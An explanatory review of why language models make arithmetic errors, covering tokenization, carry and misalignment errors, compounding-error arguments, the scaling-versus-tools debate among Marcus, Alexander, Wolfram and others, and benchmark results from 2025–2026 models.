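# Simple quantitative reasoning in language models: tuning or a different approach?

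## What are the failures, and what would count as a fix?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is trained on a very large body of writing and picks up some ability to calculate along the way, but that ability is uneven. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) note that such models have won medals at international mathematics competitions and proved new lemmas, but show that leading models of 2025 make mistakes when adding two long numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers and told each model to write only the answer. Every model that didn't run code became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits.

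Newer models do much better when they can work through a problem before answering. In October, Mohsenvand (*Sketchpad*, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 220 sums and products at a high reasoning setting, and it got 217 right. The three errors were all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, and nothing in the wrong replies distinguished them from the right ones. A few lines of ordinary code would have answered all 220 correctly.

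There are two broad ways to close that gap. Tuning means changing the prompts, the training data, the format of the numbers or the training signal, while the network's learned weights (the numbers adjusted during training) still do all the computing. Exact computation means calculating with explicit rules that give the right answer every time, as a calculator or a program does.

### How a model reads and writes a number

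A language model receives a number as one or more tokens, not as a quantity. Tokens are the pieces into which software cuts text before the model processes it. According to OpenAI's help pages, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways, and *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) compared the methods in use at the time. Llama 2 gave every digit its own token. GPT-4 cut numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0, where a person would group it as 8, 302 and 080. GPT-3's tokens depended on the statistics of its training text, so one three-digit number might have its own token while the next number did not.

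The tokens then pass through a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and applies all of them to each token. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. The model cannot change earlier tokens, but it can write a correction later in the text.

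Numbers come out in the order in which people write them, most significant digit first. School addition runs the other way. Take 478 + 356:

- Ones: 8 + 6 = 14. Write 4, carry 1.
- Tens: 7 + 5 = 12, and the carry makes 13. Write 3, carry 1.
- Hundreds: 4 + 3 = 7, and the carry makes 8. Write 8.

The sum of 478 and 356 is 834. A model that answers immediately has to produce the 8 before it has written anything about the tens or the ones. That is not too hard here, because 7 and 5 make more than 9 whatever happens in the ones column, so the hundreds and tens digits are enough to determine it. If the second number is 326 instead, the first digit of the answer depends on the ones column, because the tens digits, 7 and 2, add up to exactly 9 and carry only if the ones carry into them. They do (8 + 6 = 14), so the sum is 804. With 321, the ones add up to 9, nothing carries, and the sum is 799.

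*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses 147 + 255 = 402 to make the same point, and attributes much of the trouble models have with addition to this mismatch in direction. A digit of the answer can depend on digits any distance to its right. For example, 444,444 + 555,555 is 999,999, but adding one to the last digit of either number changes every digit of the answer.

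A schoolteacher would recognise many of the errors. Bie and colleagues count a "close carry" error when a model carries from a column that makes 9 or fails to carry from one that makes 10, as in answering 704 to 478 + 326. They count a misalignment when the answer begins as it would if one number were shifted sideways, as in 4780 + 326. These two errors explain more than half of the mistakes of every model they tested.

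All this concerns direct answers, which have no intermediate working. A model can also write out steps first, which researchers call chain of thought. It might write "8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 1", go on through the tens and hundreds, and then give the answer, 834. Because each carry is now in the text, the network can use it when producing later tokens, and it no longer has to compute the first digit of the final answer in a single pass through its layers. The drawback is that the text is longer, and every extra token adds another chance of an error.

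A reply doesn't always show whether the model worked through the problem or answered directly. OpenAI notes that its reasoning models (models that work through a problem before replying) generate internal tokens that do not appear in the answer. A reply of just "834" may therefore follow a page of hidden working, which matters when comparing tests that all appear to ask for only the answer.

### Three kinds of question

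"Simple quantitative reasoning" covers at least three sorts of task, and a right answer means something different in each.

A bare sum, such as 478 + 356, gives the numbers and the operation and has exactly one right answer. Bie and colleagues ignored commas and stray words around the number but required every digit to match, so a hundred-digit sum with one wrong digit counted as a failure.

In a short word problem, the model has to work out which operations to use. *Can Neural Networks Do Arithmetic?* (Testolin, 2024) gives an example from a set of test problems, which asks how much Bruce pays for 7 kg of grapes at 70 per kg and 9 kg of mangoes at 55 per kg. The only correct answer is 7 × 70 + 9 × 55 = 490 + 495 = 985. A model can set up the right expression but multiply incorrectly, or it can set up the wrong expression, such as (7 + 9) × (70 + 55), and correctly calculate its value as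 2,000. A calculator helps only with the first kind of error.

In a physical estimate, the solver must also assume the numbers. To estimate the mass of the air in a classroom, for example, we might assume that the room is 10 m long, 8 m wide and 3 m high, and that air has a mass of about 1.2 kg per cubic metre. The room then holds 240 cubic metres of air, with a mass of about 290 kg. Someone who pictures a slightly smaller room will get 200 kg, which is also a good answer. Questions like this, which can only be estimated by combining assumed quantities, are called Fermi problems, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The natural way to measure the error is in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, using the absolute value of the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the accepted value. An answer of 3 kg is off by about two orders of magnitude.

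Sums and estimates have different standards of correctness, since a wrong final digit makes a sum wrong but doesn't matter in an estimate. The causes of error also differ. A person or model that remembers air as a hundred times lighter than it is will underestimate its mass by the same factor, even with flawless arithmetic. Evidence about one kind of task therefore doesn't apply to the other without further argument.

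Some questions fall in between, because calculation can't determine a single answer but some answers are definitely wrong. Testolin also describes a test in which Sam hands over 50 dollars for a book and gets some change, and the model must pick the plausible prices from a list that includes 45 and 37, which are right, and 55 and 59, which are wrong.

### Five kinds of fix

Researchers have tried a great many remedies. They fall into five groups, here from the lightest to the most radical.

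1. Ask for written steps. Nothing in the model changes, only the prompt. The prompt may simply invite the model to show its working, or it may lay down a procedure. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, for example, had models recast the numbers in a multiplication as polynomials, so that 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and each digit comes with a label for its place.
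2. Train more, or train better. This includes larger models, more arithmetic in the training data, and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. The hope is usually for length generalisation: getting longer problems right than any in the training data.
3. Change the number format, the position code or the training signal. Commas can make the tokens line up by place value, and writing the digits in reverse puts the ones first, where the carries start. The position code is the information that tells a transformer where each token stands, and a special one can mark each digit's place within its number. A different training signal might reward each correct step instead of only the final answer.
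4. Call an outside tool. The model writes an expression or a short program, separate software runs it, and the result goes back into the text. The pair is a hybrid system: a language model joined to a component that does exact computation.
5. Build exact computation into the network. Mohsenvand cites work that places fixed, unlearned arithmetic modules inside a language model, and other work that translates a program directly into a transformer's weights.

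Written steps, better training, and changes to the format, position code or training signal all count here as tuning, because learned weights still produce every digit. Some of these changes are still drastic in practice. Ni (2026) argues in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that new ways of splitting numbers into tokens and new position codes mostly require training a model from scratch, so anyone working with a finished model has to rely on prompts, fine-tuning and tools.

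Tools and built-in modules use exact computation, but people disagree about whether a tool call counts as tuning or a different approach. It looks like tuning because the model learns to make the call through ordinary training, but the arithmetic then happens outside the model. Mohsenvand describes tool use as exact but says it moves the computation outside the network. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, classes both tool calls and written steps as workarounds that leave the underlying weakness in place. The distinction may not matter to someone who only needs the right answer.

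Mohsenvand's own system combines elements of tuning and a different approach. In Sketchpad, a small model's learned weights produce every digit of the result, which is characteristic of tuning. But a conventional program chooses which three worksheet cells the model reads at each step, leaving only 2,446 possible inputs, few enough to check every one.

### Can it, does it learn to, and does it carry it out?

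If a model answers 704 to 478 + 326 instead of 804, the missing carry doesn't show what caused the error. There may be no setting of the network's weights that could do such sums, a suitable setting may exist that training never reached, or the model may have a sound procedure and have slipped this once. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, but arguments about arithmetic in language models often fail to distinguish them.

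Whether a network can represent the procedure is a mathematical question that can be studied without training anything. Raju and Netrapalli think one can for addition, multiplication and similar tasks, citing proofs that a transformer exists which gets every case right. The proofs assume that the network can compute with unlimited precision and write as many intermediate tokens as it needs. Real models are limited in both, and a model that answers directly writes no intermediate tokens at all. Zhang holds the opposite view, that the layers that would have to compute the result can only approximate exact operations, whatever their weights.

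Training may not find the procedure, because it favours whatever makes the next token more predictable, and a shortcut that works on nearly all the sums in the data brings nearly all of the benefit. There are signs that networks do not learn the school method. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers trained on addition learned to get the most significant digit right first and the ones digit last, the reverse of the order in which carries travel. When trained to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, they learned the digits of the answer from both ends at once. It is therefore risky to assume that a model that adds well adds as a child does, though the order of learning does not prove that the finished network uses an odd method.

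A model's ability to explain a method doesn't show that it can apply it. Zhang reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, called 9.11 larger than 9.9 and put the difference at 0.21, yet correctly explained how to compare decimals when asked. Textbooks contain many such explanations, so a model can learn to reproduce them without learning to apply them.

Language models can fail to execute a method reliably even when they are given it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution separately by giving models the method and a dictionary that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total without writing out intermediate steps. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best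 of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Models fail at long calculations partly because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, that probability falls to one half after about 69 steps; at 99.9%, it takes about 693. A sum of two 1,000-digit numbers has a thousand columns, so a model working column by column could make only about one error in 9,500 columns if it were to get nine in ten such sums right.

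Real errors don't always occur independently at a constant rate. Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors behave much like independent coin flips. But Raju and Netrapalli, who tested reasoning models on a wider range of tasks, found that a constant error rate per token fitted their results poorly. They propose that small errors build up across the text until one of them produces a wrong token. Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate rose during a run, partly because models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the context. Models that reason before answering did not show that effect.

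## Who thinks tuning is enough, and who does not?

If the error rate per step keeps falling as models improve, they will eventually get long sums right and tuning is enough. If it stops falling too soon, or if models aren't following a procedure at all, something else has to do the calculating. People who have argued about this since 2020 mostly agree on which sums models get wrong, but disagree about what the errors are evidence of. Several have made predictions that we can check.

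### Arithmetic that improved with size

The optimistic case began with GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its developers prompted it with a few solved examples followed by a new problem. The model got 100% of two-digit additions right, 98.9% of two-digit subtractions, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. Its accuracy was much lower on harder problems. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports 25.5% on four-digit addition, 9.3% on five-digit addition and 29.2% on multiplying two two-digit numbers.

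The comparison between model sizes drew more attention than the scores. Accuracy jumped between the second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters (learned weights), and the largest, with 175 billion, although nobody had programmed arithmetic into either. Adding a few lines of solved examples to the prompt also more than doubled the largest model's score on three-digit addition, from 34.2%, without changing its weights.

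A sudden jump is hard to extrapolate, because the next ability might appear in the next model or never. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness came from the marking. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, all-or-nothing scores show sharp jumps with size while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Errors compound across the digits of an answer as they do across the steps of a calculation. For an answer of five digits, each right or wrong independently of the others, the chances are:

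| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

Steady progress in the left column looks like a sudden, late improvement in the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct an answer, and the improvement became gradual. They also added more test questions. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text* (2024) recounts that small models that had seemed to score zero then got a few sums right, and that accuracy declined predictably as the answers got longer. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already reported that the probability models gave to the correct answer of an arithmetic problem rose smoothly with model size.

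Some researchers question partial credit for sums. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724: a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong, but its answer is 7,000 too low. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling test, edit distance correlates poorly with getting the exact answer, which is what people usually want. There is also evidence that some jumps in performance are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes three tasks on which the jump appeared under every available metric, including ones that award partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a tipping point on two multiple-choice exams even with continuous measures.

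For arithmetic, the level at which per-digit accuracy stops rising matters more than whether the leap is an illusion. Rising per-digit accuracy supports the case for tuning, but a model needs about 99.9% accuracy per digit to get a hundred-digit answer right nine times in ten, and its accuracy can level off below that.

### Digits the model never saw

Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented with GPT-3 from June 2020, thought OpenAI was to blame for many of the model's mistakes. GPT-3's tokenizer split numbers inconsistently, and the model received tokens rather than individual digits, so it had to learn each token's value from how people used it.

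Gwern's best evidence is that small changes in formatting greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic. Matt Brockman tested thousands of sums and found that the model's accuracy rose several-fold when he wrote the numbers with commas, and rose again when he added dollar signs. He attributes the gain from commas to more consistent tokens. Gwern also mentions that people may use commas more when they write out arithmetic, in which case the commas may steer the model towards better examples. On either explanation, GPT-3 could already do more arithmetic than the test with plain numbers had shown.

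He concluded from this that a model's answers can prove that it knows something, but not that it doesn't. Before deciding that language models will never solve some problem, he would rule out four other causes of failure: too little room for text, a poor prompt, tokens that hide information the model needs, and randomness in choosing the output. He also noted that GPT-3 could solve some simple maths problems through a step-by-step dialogue when it couldn't solve them in one go.

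The rule is a useful guard against hasty dismissals, but someone could use it to excuse any failure, since there is always another prompt to try. The argument about tokens is easier to test. Gwern did not expect size alone to help much where tokenization hides the relevant information, and he predicted this for rhyme. By the same argument, models that receive each digit as a separate token should calculate much better than models that don't, and any remaining errors need another explanation.

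### Fixing the flubs

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, based his confidence on the track record of earlier models. In *My Bet*, a post from June 2022, he described a cycle. Someone releases a model, and a critic shows it failing at a trivial task and says the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model of the same sort then succeeds at it, and the critic moves on to a slightly harder one. The critic was usually Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University.

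Alexander took nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2 and gave them to the latest version of GPT-3. Two of them involved numbers. GPT-2 had answered that two trophies plus another made five, and that four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies. The newer model correctly answered three and four. It got between five and seven of the nine prompts right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Alexander also scored the newer version at 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He concluded that each of Marcus's examples gets fixed "within a year or two". A later post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, found that GPT-4 could solve 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

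Marcus had replied the day after *My Bet* appeared, before OpenAI released GPT-4. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he granted that the models had improved but argued that specific examples get fixed while the general weaknesses remain. His collaborator Ernest Davis also spotted a flaw in the test. Alexander had rerun only the questions that the old model got wrong, so the test could not show whether the new model did worse on any of the others. The later GPT-4 result has the same flaw. Davis went through the full set of questions and found a smaller improvement, with some answers getting worse.

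Marcus offered to bet that, given access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander turned the bet down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. They disagreed about how far later models would improve. Alexander had watched GPT models learn to multiply two-digit and then three-digit numbers as they grew, and he remarked that he has trouble multiplying three-digit numbers in his own head. In his view, enough pattern-matching can grow into logical reasoning. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning. He gave the same chance that artificial general intelligence would descend from the methods behind GPT-3 without a shift towards the hand-added symbolic parts that Marcus favours.

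In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had portrayed him as saying GPT's failures "prove" that statistical AI is a dead end. Alexander's post now has "provide evidence" instead.

Alexander's pattern fits common-sense questions better than sums. A list of trick questions about trophies and cookies is finite, but anyone can make a sum harder by adding digits. Each new model could handle longer sums than the last and still fail once the numbers got long enough. His evidence is a good reason to expect that limit to keep rising, but a weaker reason to expect that it will stop mattering.

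### An endless supply of bugs

Stephen Wolfram reached the opposite conclusion in January 2023, in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*. He had a commercial interest, since his company makes Wolfram|Alpha, which turns questions into precise code and runs it. His examples are still good, though. When he asked ChatGPT for 3 to the power 73, it gave a wrong number in a fluent reply. The correct answer has 35 digits, but a person could work it out by hand in eight multiplications, using repeated squaring. ChatGPT also gave wrong answers for an integral, the circumference of an ellipse and the distance from Chicago to Tokyo. When asked for the largest countries in Central America, it listed them in the wrong order, even though it seemed to have learned their areas correctly.

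Wolfram grants that someone could fix any particular bug of this kind, but he objects that covering even a tiny corner of what Wolfram|Alpha does would mean fixing "an almost infinite number" of them. He says machine learning often gets something right 95% of the time and then can't get rid of the other 5%, which is fine for an essay but not for anything that has to be perfect. He also gives a theoretical reason, computational irreducibility, which is the idea that some computations have no shortcut.

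The argument depends on what counts as one bug. If every wrong power of three is a separate bug, there are infinitely many, and no amount of tuning will fix them all. But Brockman's commas helped with long numbers in general, and a model that learned to carry properly would get a huge number of sums right. Wolfram's view therefore predicts that each fix will help only with similar problems, so training on powers of three shouldn't do much for ellipses. It also predicts that some errors will persist. Errors in sums and products have become rare but still occur, with three in 220 in Mohsenvand's October test.

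### No partial credit

In October 2023, someone on X told Marcus that transformers can multiply and sent him a paper about MathGLM, a model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) praised the test but disagreed that it showed transformers can multiply. MathGLM got 85.16% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5.43% for ChatGPT, but a pocket calculator would get them all right. Marcus argued that 47,323 × 19,223 is 909,690,029, with "no partial credit for coming close". MathGLM also did worse as the numbers got larger and there were fewer training examples. He took this as a sign that it was generalising from similar problems it had seen and had not learned a rule for multiplication.

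A model could produce scores like that and still have learned the rule. Multiplying two five-digit numbers the school way takes 25 single-digit products. If a model used this method and got each product right 99.36% of the time, with no other errors, it would score about 85%. On eight-digit numbers, which need 64 products, it would score about 66%. We'd therefore expect scores to decline whether a model applies the method with occasional errors or has no method. To distinguish the two, we would have to check how steep the decline is and whether errors cluster on problems unlike the training data. If Marcus is right, accuracy should fall steeply away from familiar examples, whatever the amount of data.

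Zhang blames the gap between describing a method and carrying it out, and says that scale, data and prompting will not close it. He gives three causes. First, the vector that represents a number blends all the contexts in which the number appears. For example, Llama 2 continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Second, a transformer's attention can only mix information from the tokens already there, and its other layers can only approximate multiplication and memorise patterns instead. Third, training treats an explanation of multiplication and a worked multiplication as two pieces of text to predict, without connecting them.

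To support the third claim, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems as instructions, as equations and as sentences containing the result. Llama 2's internal vectors for the instructions formed a group well away from the other two. But instructions also look very different from equations, which may explain the distance, and distance between vectors doesn't show that the model can't use one form when working with the other. The second claim is also questionable. A network that works digit by digit needs only the hundred products of single digits and a way to handle the carries, so it never has to multiply large quantities.

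Zhang analyzes only models without tools or reasoning steps, but suggests that reasoning models probably face similar constraints. His testable predictions are that the separation between instructions and execution should also appear in reasoning models, and that models should keep failing on unfamiliar formats while handling variations on familiar ones.

### New training, new designs, or a calculator

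Some researchers think that learned networks can do exact arithmetic but that ordinary training won't teach them how. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a network trained on written steps that were gradually removed. Its early layers computed and stored the products of pairs of digits, and its later layers retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer. A network with standard training never developed this structure. According to the computer science department's account, *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication*, nobody programmed the structure in. This counts against the claim that networks never find a method. Zhang could reply, as he does about an earlier experiment, that a network trained only on arithmetic never has to use its number vectors for dates and software versions as well.

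In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was calling for a bigger change than tuning: systems that learn how the world works. He has argued that a language model's errors compound as it writes. But he didn't want hand-written rules either, and Scientific American quotes him as calling neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, thinks adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake". So someone can doubt that tuning will teach today's language models arithmetic and still not want to build a calculator into them.

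Others reject the choice between tuning and a different approach. People use calculators, and nobody takes that as proof that they can't think. In *AI can write poetry, but it struggles with math*, a 2024 New York Times story carried by The Star, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, said, "Everybody wants the answer to AI to be one thing," and called that "foolish." By then ChatGPT was passing some large multiplications and divisions to a calculator program, and so was Khanmigo, the tutor made by the education non-profit Khan Academy. Even Wolfram says that people are no better suited than machine learning to work that has to be perfect. The comparison with people who use calculators is limited, because a person generally knows when a calculation is too hard to do in their head. If Hammond's view is right, models with tools should make few arithmetic mistakes,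 and the remaining errors should come from not using the tool or from giving it the wrong calculation.

### Has anyone changed their mind?

Marcus thinks events have proved him right. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that a language model that calls Python is a neurosymbolic system. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2018 that recent progress came from taking in data and "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replied that calling Python is putting programs inside. By April 2026 he was making the same case about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a leaked 3,167-line component of it, full of ordinary if-then rules, and called it "massive vindication". In May he posted that the trend was "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for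 30 years.

Some of Marcus's critics see this as a retreat from a bold claim (language models are the wrong approach) to a mild one (they need tools). His earlier writing mostly contradicts them. In a 2018 paper he wrote that there was no need to abandon deep learning, and in a 2023 essay on multiplication he wrote that "some kind of hybrid may well work". But the success of hybrids supports only half of his position, because it shows that tools help but not that a network couldn't learn to manage without them. Claude Code doesn't settle that question either, because its language model and the code around it were improving at the same time.

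Hybrids also fail sometimes, though less often than pure networks in an experiment Marcus cites in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three blocks, a network joined to a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best pure network. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the pure networks never did. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus still argue against the idea that scaling is all you need.

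Other people have changed their views. By Marcus's account, LeCun dismissed his criticisms in 2018 and again in May 2022, then turned against pure language models a few months later. Early in 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had spent several weeks on, and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Knuth was impressed by deduction and creative problem solving, but a model can be good at both and still make carrying errors in arithmetic. The broader dispute continued through the summer. In July, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) described the science of how these models reason as far from settled, two months after an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in one attempt.

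### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models fix the flubs (Alexander) | Any given error disappears within a year or two | The same short sums defeat several generations of models |
| Progress is smooth (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Accuracy per digit rises steadily with size | It levels off while long sums still fail |
| Tokens hide the digits (Gwern) | Consistent digit tokens remove many errors | Models that see each digit do no better |
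| The bugs are endless (Wolfram) | Each fix helps only with problems of its own kind | One change fixes many kinds of calculation |
| Networks learn no rule (Marcus) | Accuracy drops away from the training examples, however many there are | A pure network trained on short problems is reliable on much longer ones |
| Models can't execute what they explain (Zhang) | Unfamiliar formats keep failing, in reasoning models too | Reasoning models handle new formats reliably |
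| Learning needs a new training signal (University of Chicago) | The right signal produces a working method where standard training fails | Standard training finds the method, or the new signal works only on toy problems |
| People use calculators too (Hammond) | With a tool, the remaining errors lie in choosing and setting up the sum | Models with tools still get the arithmetic itself wrong |

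## How well do current models calculate?

Most of these predictions depend on how often models get sums wrong and what the wrong answers look like. For addition, the fullest evidence comes from Bie and colleagues at Google, who published their results in February 2026. For the test described at the start, they gave each model 10,000 sums of up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Six of the models could not run code: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download. A seventh, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that can run code, did much better. All seven date from 2025 or earlier.

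The instruction ruled out only visible working. GPT-5, for example, can reason before it replies, and the group doesn't report a reasoning setting for it. Some of the answers may therefore have come after a good deal of hidden working.

### Shifted numbers and close carries

Accuracy didn't fall smoothly as the numbers got longer. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, and they occasionally failed even on two- and three-digit numbers. Bigger models generally did better than smaller ones. None of the several other prompts tested made a significant difference.

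Misalignment and close carries, the two errors described earlier, account for most of the failures. To detect a misalignment, the group compared each wrong answer with the sums that result from shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so a wrong answer that begins 567900 counts as a misalignment. Only the first six digits have to match, because models tend to make further mistakes as they go on. A six-digit match by chance is very unlikely (about 0.002%).

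To identify close carries, the group read each answer from left to right until the first wrong digit, then looked at the column to its right. In 10 + 19 = 29, the ones column makes 9, so an answer in the thirties has an extra carry. In 11 + 19 = 30, the ones column makes 10, so an answer in the twenties is missing a carry. This error cannot occur in 199 + 199 = 398, because the ones and tens columns make 18 and 19.

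| Model (no visible steps, no tools) | Share of errors that are misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Of the 70,000 answers from all seven models, 17,971, or more than a quarter, contained one or both of these errors. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and occasionally had thousands of digits.

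Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the numbers. A close carry error usually leaves nearly all the other digits right, but a misalignment can make digits wrong throughout the answer. A score that gives credit for each correct digit would therefore penalize Claude's errors much less, although both kinds make the sum wrong.

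Other carrying mistakes were much rarer. These models mostly failed at the boundary between 9 and 10, as we'd expect if they only estimate whether a column reaches ten. A model that carried at random would also carry from columns that add up to 5 and fail to carry from columns that add up to 15.

The misalignments can be used to test Gwern's claim that tokenization causes the errors. GPT-5's tokenizer, like GPT-4's, groups digits in threes from the left, which can leave a shorter token at the end. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to receive each digit separately, usually shifted it by one place.

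So tokens influence the errors, but the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, which is the opposite of what Gwern's argument predicts. The models also differ in size and training, so consistent tokens might still help if everything else stayed the same. Still, the comparison shows that giving a model separate digits isn't enough to make it line them up correctly.

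Bie and colleagues conclude that today's models haven't learned a reliable way to add, although transformers should be able to represent one. They think tools or training aimed at arithmetic could probably fix this weakness. But like Wolfram, they doubt that fixing weaknesses one at a time will ever produce a generally reliable system.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun's argument about compounding errors applies the earlier rule for independent steps to every token a model writes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) sets out his 2023 version, in which each token has a probability e of being wrong, so a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. However small e is, that probability approaches zero as the text gets longer.

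*Beyond Exponential Decay* accepts the formula for independent errors but argues that a language model's errors are not independent, because the model can look back over what it has written. There is some evidence that error rates fall partway through a text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a theoretical study of learning by imitation, finds that a model's performance depends on how far its complete outputs differ from those it imitates, not on length itself. This is not very reassuring for long sums, because the difference may grow with the number of places where a model can make a mistake.

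*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally restates LeCun's argument, assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption holds when a model gives only the answer to a sum, because one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong whatever follows, but not when the model writes out its working and can correct a mistake. Long addition without working is therefore close to the best case for LeCun's argument, and Bie and colleagues tested it on that task.

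They treated each close carry as independently having probability p of being wrong. If no other errors occur, a sum with n close carries is then correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About one column in five is a close carry, so a sum with 15 close carries has about 75 digits, and one with 200 has about 1,000.

| Error rate per close carry | Sum right with 15 close carries | Sum right with 200 close carries |
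|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.1% | 98.5% | 81.9% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 98.0% |

The group selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and chose p for each model so that the formula matched the model's overall error rate. They then checked where in each sum the first error occurred. If a model errs at each close carry independently with probability p, its first error should come after i successes with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. The actual errors often followed this pattern closely, especially those of Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted at the last close carry, which fits a general rise in accuracy towards the right-hand end of a number.

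This is good evidence that close carry errors are mostly independent, but it supports only part of LeCun's argument. The group left out misalignments, which are the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that shifts an entire number sideways has made one large mistake, which compounding small chances of error doesn't describe well. The test also used a single value of n, so it shows where errors fall within sums of similar difficulty but doesn't directly show how fast accuracy drops as sums get harder.

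Even where the formula holds, it doesn't predict whether p will stay the same in later models. At an error rate of 1%, a model can correctly answer nine in ten sums of up to about 50 digits. At 0.1%, the limit is about 500 digits, far more than almost anyone needs. Each tenfold fall in p raises the limit about tenfold, so the argument matters less in practice with every improvement, although accuracy still approaches zero as sums get longer.

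Language models' calculation errors still matter when the work is easy but there is a lot of it. Ten thousand short additions in a company's accounts give a model as many chances to make a mistake as a few very long sums, and one mistake can make the final total wrong. A program that adds exactly avoids these mistakes, however many additions there are.

### Newer models on bare calculations

The models in the Google test are now old. In the most recent test of long sums, the October one described at the start, GPT-6.1 Sol made errors only at 300 and 1,000 digits. It used a high reasoning setting, so its success reflects extensive working as well as a better model. We can't tell from this result how far p has fallen for answers without working.

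Ni tested models from earlier in 2026 on a wider range of tasks. The largest of the three tests, the Number Cookbook, combines tasks such as adding, comparing, rounding and counting digits with four ways of writing numbers: whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. That gives 44 combinations, each with shorter and longer inputs. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

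| Model | Working | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Setting not reported | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Setting not reported | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 | Minimal hidden reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
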